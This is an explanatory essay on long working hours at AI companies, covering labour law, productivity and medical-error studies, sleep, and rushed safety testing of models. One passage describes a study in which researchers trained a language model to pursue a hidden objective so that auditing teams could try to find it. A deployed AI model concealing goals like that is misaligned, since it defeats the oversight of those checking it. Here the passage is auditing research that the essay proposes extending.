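US federal law does not limit how many hours an adult may work in a week. The Fair Labor Standards Act discourages long weeks by making employers pay one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours, but it exempts many software staff who earn a salary of at least $684 a week. California sets a higher threshold for software professionals, $122,573.13 a year in 2026, but salaries for researchers at frontier AI companies are well above it.

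The exemption makes long hours much cheaper for an employer. With overtime pay, a 72-hour week costs 88 hours' wages, because each of the 32 hours past 40 counts as an hour and a half. The company pays an exempt researcher no extra salary for those 32 hours.

The European Union's Working Time Directive limits the average week to 48 hours, including overtime. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU and normally averages hours over 17 weeks. A researcher there could therefore work 72 hours a week for four weeks before a release and 40 hours a week for the other 13, for an average of 47.5. A fifth week at 72 hours would put the average over the limit.

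British employees can opt out of the 48-hour weekly limit in writing, and some EU countries allow this too. An employer may not dismiss or punish an employee for refusing, and employees who opt out can withdraw their agreement later, usually with seven days' notice. But a recruit who receives the opt-out form with their other starting paperwork may still sign it to avoid seeming uncommitted.

A researcher who signs the opt-out still has the right to 11 hours' rest between working days and, on average, one day off a week. That leaves at most six 13-hour days, or 78 hours a week, which allows a 996 schedule but not a 90-hour sprint. The main limits do not apply to people who genuinely control their own hours, such as senior executives. A company might argue that its researchers are exempt for this reason, but the argument would be weak for someone who works on Sunday because her manager wants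 to release a model on Monday.

China has the strictest rules, with a standard week of 40 hours and a limit of 36 hours of overtime a month. Even with two hours of breaks a day, someone on a 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) works 60 hours a week, or about 87 hours of overtime a month. In 2019, programmers protested against the schedule through an online project called 996.ICU, named after the joke that people who worked such hours would end up in intensive care. Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma defended the schedule as a blessing for young workers.

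On 26 August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry published ten model cases on overtime. In one, a courier company had dismissed an employee named Zhang during his probation because he refused to work 996. An arbitration commission awarded him 8,000 yuan, about a month's pay. The 996 schedule already broke the labour law, although news reports often describe the publication as the moment when China outlawed it. The cases showed courts and employers how to apply the existing law. Employees still usually have to complain to benefit from it, and may not do so for fear of losing their jobs.

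### What the extra hours produce

The best-known evidence on long hours and output comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where hours varied with the army's need for shells and output was easy to count. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), John Pencavel analysed government investigators' records of weekly hours and output, mostly of women workers. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. Weeks without a rest day were also less productive.

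A simple curve can reproduce these results. On this curve, each hour up to the 49th adds one unit of output. The value of another hour then falls steadily, reaching zero at 63 hours and becoming negative after that, so output at 70 hours equals output at 56. The table compares this curve with a worker who never tires.

| Weekly hours | Output if each hour is equally productive | Output on the munitions curve |
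|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 55.7 |
| 72 | 72 | 53.1 |

Going from a 50-hour week to a 72-hour "996" week adds 44 per cent to working time but only about 6 per cent to output. A company with 100 people on 996 could match their output by employing 107 people for 50 hours each. Output is higher at Brin's 60 hours than at either 50 or 72, but this is weak support for a 60-hour week because the point at which output peaks depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating hours to output.

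The number of hours at which output peaks could be higher or lower for AI research than for making shells. A researcher can spend an hour waiting for an experiment to finish, which is less tiring than working at a lathe. But her most valuable contribution might be one good idea a month, and tiredness could keep her from having it without reducing the amount of code she writes. A laboratory also can't easily find seven more people as good as the 100 it has. No comparable study has measured how frontier researchers' output varies with the number of hours they work.

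### Errors, sleep and illness

For safety work, mistakes may matter more than total output. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) reports a randomised trial at a Boston hospital. Newly qualified doctors worked either the traditional schedule, which averaged about 85 hours a week with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, or a new one, which averaged about 65 hours a week with shifts of at most about 16 hours. Observers followed the doctors and recorded what they did.

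On the traditional schedule, the doctors made 136 serious errors for every 1,000 days of patient care, compared with 100 on the new one. Many of the errors were caught before they did any harm, and the trial was too small to establish whether more patients were injured on the traditional schedule.

Larger trials found that allowing longer shifts did not make patients worse off. Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to standard limits on shifts or to flexible rules that allowed longer ones. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1 per cent died or had serious complications under the flexible rules and 9.0 per cent under the standard ones. Silber and colleagues (2019) compared 63 programmes in internal medicine. Deaths within 30 days fell from 12.6 to 12.5 per cent in the flexible programmes and from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent in the others. The difference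 between these changes was within the margin the researchers had set in advance as acceptable.

These results conflict with the Boston trial less than they seem to. Both large trials kept the limit of 80 hours a week on average, so they tested how to arrange the hours, not whether 80 is too many. In the second, doctors under the flexible rules slept only about 11 minutes less per day. Hospitals also have nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors who can catch an intern's mistake before it kills a patient. An AI company would need similar checks on its testers' work before it could find the trials reassuring.

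Shorter shifts can do harm if the same number of people have to do the same work. In a 2020 trial in six children's intensive care units, Landrigan and colleagues found that doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on schedules without 24-hour shifts, compared with 79 on schedules with them. Each doctor was responsible for more patients on the shorter shifts, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. An AI company that limited its safety team to 50 hours a week but kept the same release date might similarly end up with worse tests.

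The effects of long hours depend largely on how much they cut into sleep. If someone works 90 hours a week and needs another 35 for meals, travel, washing and everything else, she can sleep about six hours a night. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) kept healthy adults to fixed amounts of sleep for two weeks in a laboratory. Those allowed six hours or less a night eventually did as badly on tests of attention and memory as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, and they were largely unaware of how much worse they had become. A tired tester may therefore sincerely tell her manager that she is fine to carry on.

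Long hours can also damage health over many years. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that working 55 hours a week or more caused 745,000 deaths from stroke and heart disease in 2016. People who worked those hours had a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke and a 17 per cent higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40 hours. The estimate relies on observational studies, so poverty or stressful jobs may explain some of the difference. For a healthy young researcher, the added risk over a few years is small. If 20 in 10,000 such people would otherwise have a stroke over a given period, a 35 per cent increase would mean seven more.

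AI companies may lose experienced people to ill health well before that. Lilian Weng, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and felt unable to keep up with the pace, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026). She did not name the illness, and it is unclear from her statement whether long hours caused it.

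Fewer hours may not relieve every kind of strain. Several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, took mental health leave, according to a Financial Times report that 이 (2026) relays in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. The article connects their distress to the dangers they study.

### Tired testers and short schedules

Safety testing can fail because the testers are exhausted or because they have too little time. Rest would help only with the exhaustion. The two problems often occur together, because a manager who knows her team will work 90 hours a week can promise an earlier release.

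Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one in every 1,000 conversations, and a team has to discover this by reading transcripts. Suppose also that the team can read 500 transcripts on a short schedule and 3,000 on a longer one, and that rested testers recognise every dangerous case while tired ones miss a third. The table shows the chance that the team notices at least one dangerous case.

| Testers | 500 records | 3,000 records |
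|---|---|---|
| Rested | 39% | 95% |
| Tired | 28% | 86% |

With these numbers, tired testers with enough time do much better than rested testers with too little. The result would reverse if tiredness made people miss nearly everything. Some tests, such as a several-week trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, also have a minimum length that overtime can't reduce.

The most detailed account of shorter schedules is an April 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI. Citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, the newspaper reported that staff and outside groups had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, down from months. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one person who tested that model said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI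 was about to release.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a computer can run and score, because thousands of them can finish overnight, but it is less convincing for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. The company said the versions were practically the same.

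METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, confirmed part of this account. When OpenAI released the model later that month, METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might have produced better performance. Such an evaluation can therefore underestimate what a model can do, though this doesn't mean that o3 was unsafe to release.

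The closest thing to direct evidence about tired safety staff comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had little more than a week for their tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to the Journal's sources, an analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI defended its process, and its published report on GPT-4o rated persuasion a medium risk, which its rules allowed. A spokesperson had earlier told The Washington Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

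This case cannot show whether more sleep would have changed the result, because the same people were short of both sleep and time. The pressure on testing appears to have continued. In 2026, executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by saying that tests had to move fast.

Researchers could separate the two effects with an experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave four teams a limited time to find it, and three teams did. A company could repeat the exercise with many more teams, vary the number of days each team had, and compare teams on 50-hour weeks with volunteers on 72-hour weeks. The researchers would know what they had hidden, so they could count what each team missed.

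### Whether long hours drive out objectors

Long hours might also affect safety by changing who works at AI companies. People who dislike the terms can turn down the job, as Rilla invites applicants to do in its advertisement, or accept a buyout like Cognition's. If those who refuse are more willing to challenge a manager, the remaining staff will raise fewer objections. Weekend work also makes it harder to hire people, more often women, who care for children or elderly parents, as Quartz notes. A team of people in their twenties without families may have less experience of how projects go wrong, though they can more easily afford to resign.

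Long hours could instead select for people who are more likely to raise safety concerns. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe have an unusually strong reason to work at weekends, and may be the most likely to object when a company skips a test. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that the company's concern with ethical AI motivates him to work hard. Daniel Kokotajlo showed commitment when he risked most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

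Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger. The nearest study, *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996), surveyed junior lawyers at two large American firms that treated long hours as a sign of commitment when they chose partners. Nearly two-thirds said they would prefer to take a 5 per cent raise as fewer hours for the same pay. The lawyers worked more than they wanted because each needed to look as committed as the others. The study supports the idea that firms use hours to select people, but it did not measure whether those selected were less likely to report a problem.

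An experiment with job advertisements could test whether the advertised hours affect applicants' willingness to object to a manager's decision. A company could randomly advertise either a 45-hour or a 70-hour week, then ask applicants to review a test report with a serious flaw that a fictional manager wants to ignore. If 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second objected, about 290 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The company would need to tell applicants the real hours before they accepted a job.

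### The case for intense work

Many of the people who work these hours are rich and sought after, and could find an easier job. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described using her free time to pursue ideas she didn't want to leave unexplored. According to Briefly's *The '996' work culture taking over Silicon Valley*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accept the pressure because they want to do the work. A law that capped such people's hours would override their judgement about how to spend a few unusual years.

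There is also a safety argument for long hours. Batson said his team aims to improve its understanding of models faster than the models change. If capabilities researchers work 80 hours a week and safety researchers work 45, safety research may fall behind. A researcher who understands a strange result may also be able to investigate it at midnight much faster than she could explain it to a colleague in the morning.

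The argument for long hours is strongest for short periods. During a live security incident, an extra day of work by the few people who understand the system could do far more good than their tiredness does harm. The argument is weaker for a permanent 72-hour week, if researchers' output levels off roughly as munitions workers' did. According to Clutch, OpenAI closed for a week in July 2025 so that its staff could rest, after reports of 80-hour weeks.

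Inaki Berenguer, a venture capitalist quoted in Slashdot's *Some Startups Are Demanding 12-Hour Days, Six Days a Week from Workers*, thinks that whoever builds first in AI will capture the market within two or three years, "so you better run faster than everyone else". But companies face the same collective action problem as with non-competes, because if they all work longer hours, none gains a lead and their staff are more tired.

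A researcher waiting for shares to vest may put up with a schedule she would otherwise refuse, so high pay doesn't prove that the hours are voluntary. The treatment of people who cut back would be better evidence. If a researcher could drop from 72 hours to 50 and keep her project, promotion prospects and shares, her colleagues' long weeks would look much more like a choice. AI companies could publish how often staff ask to reduce their hours and what happens to them afterwards.
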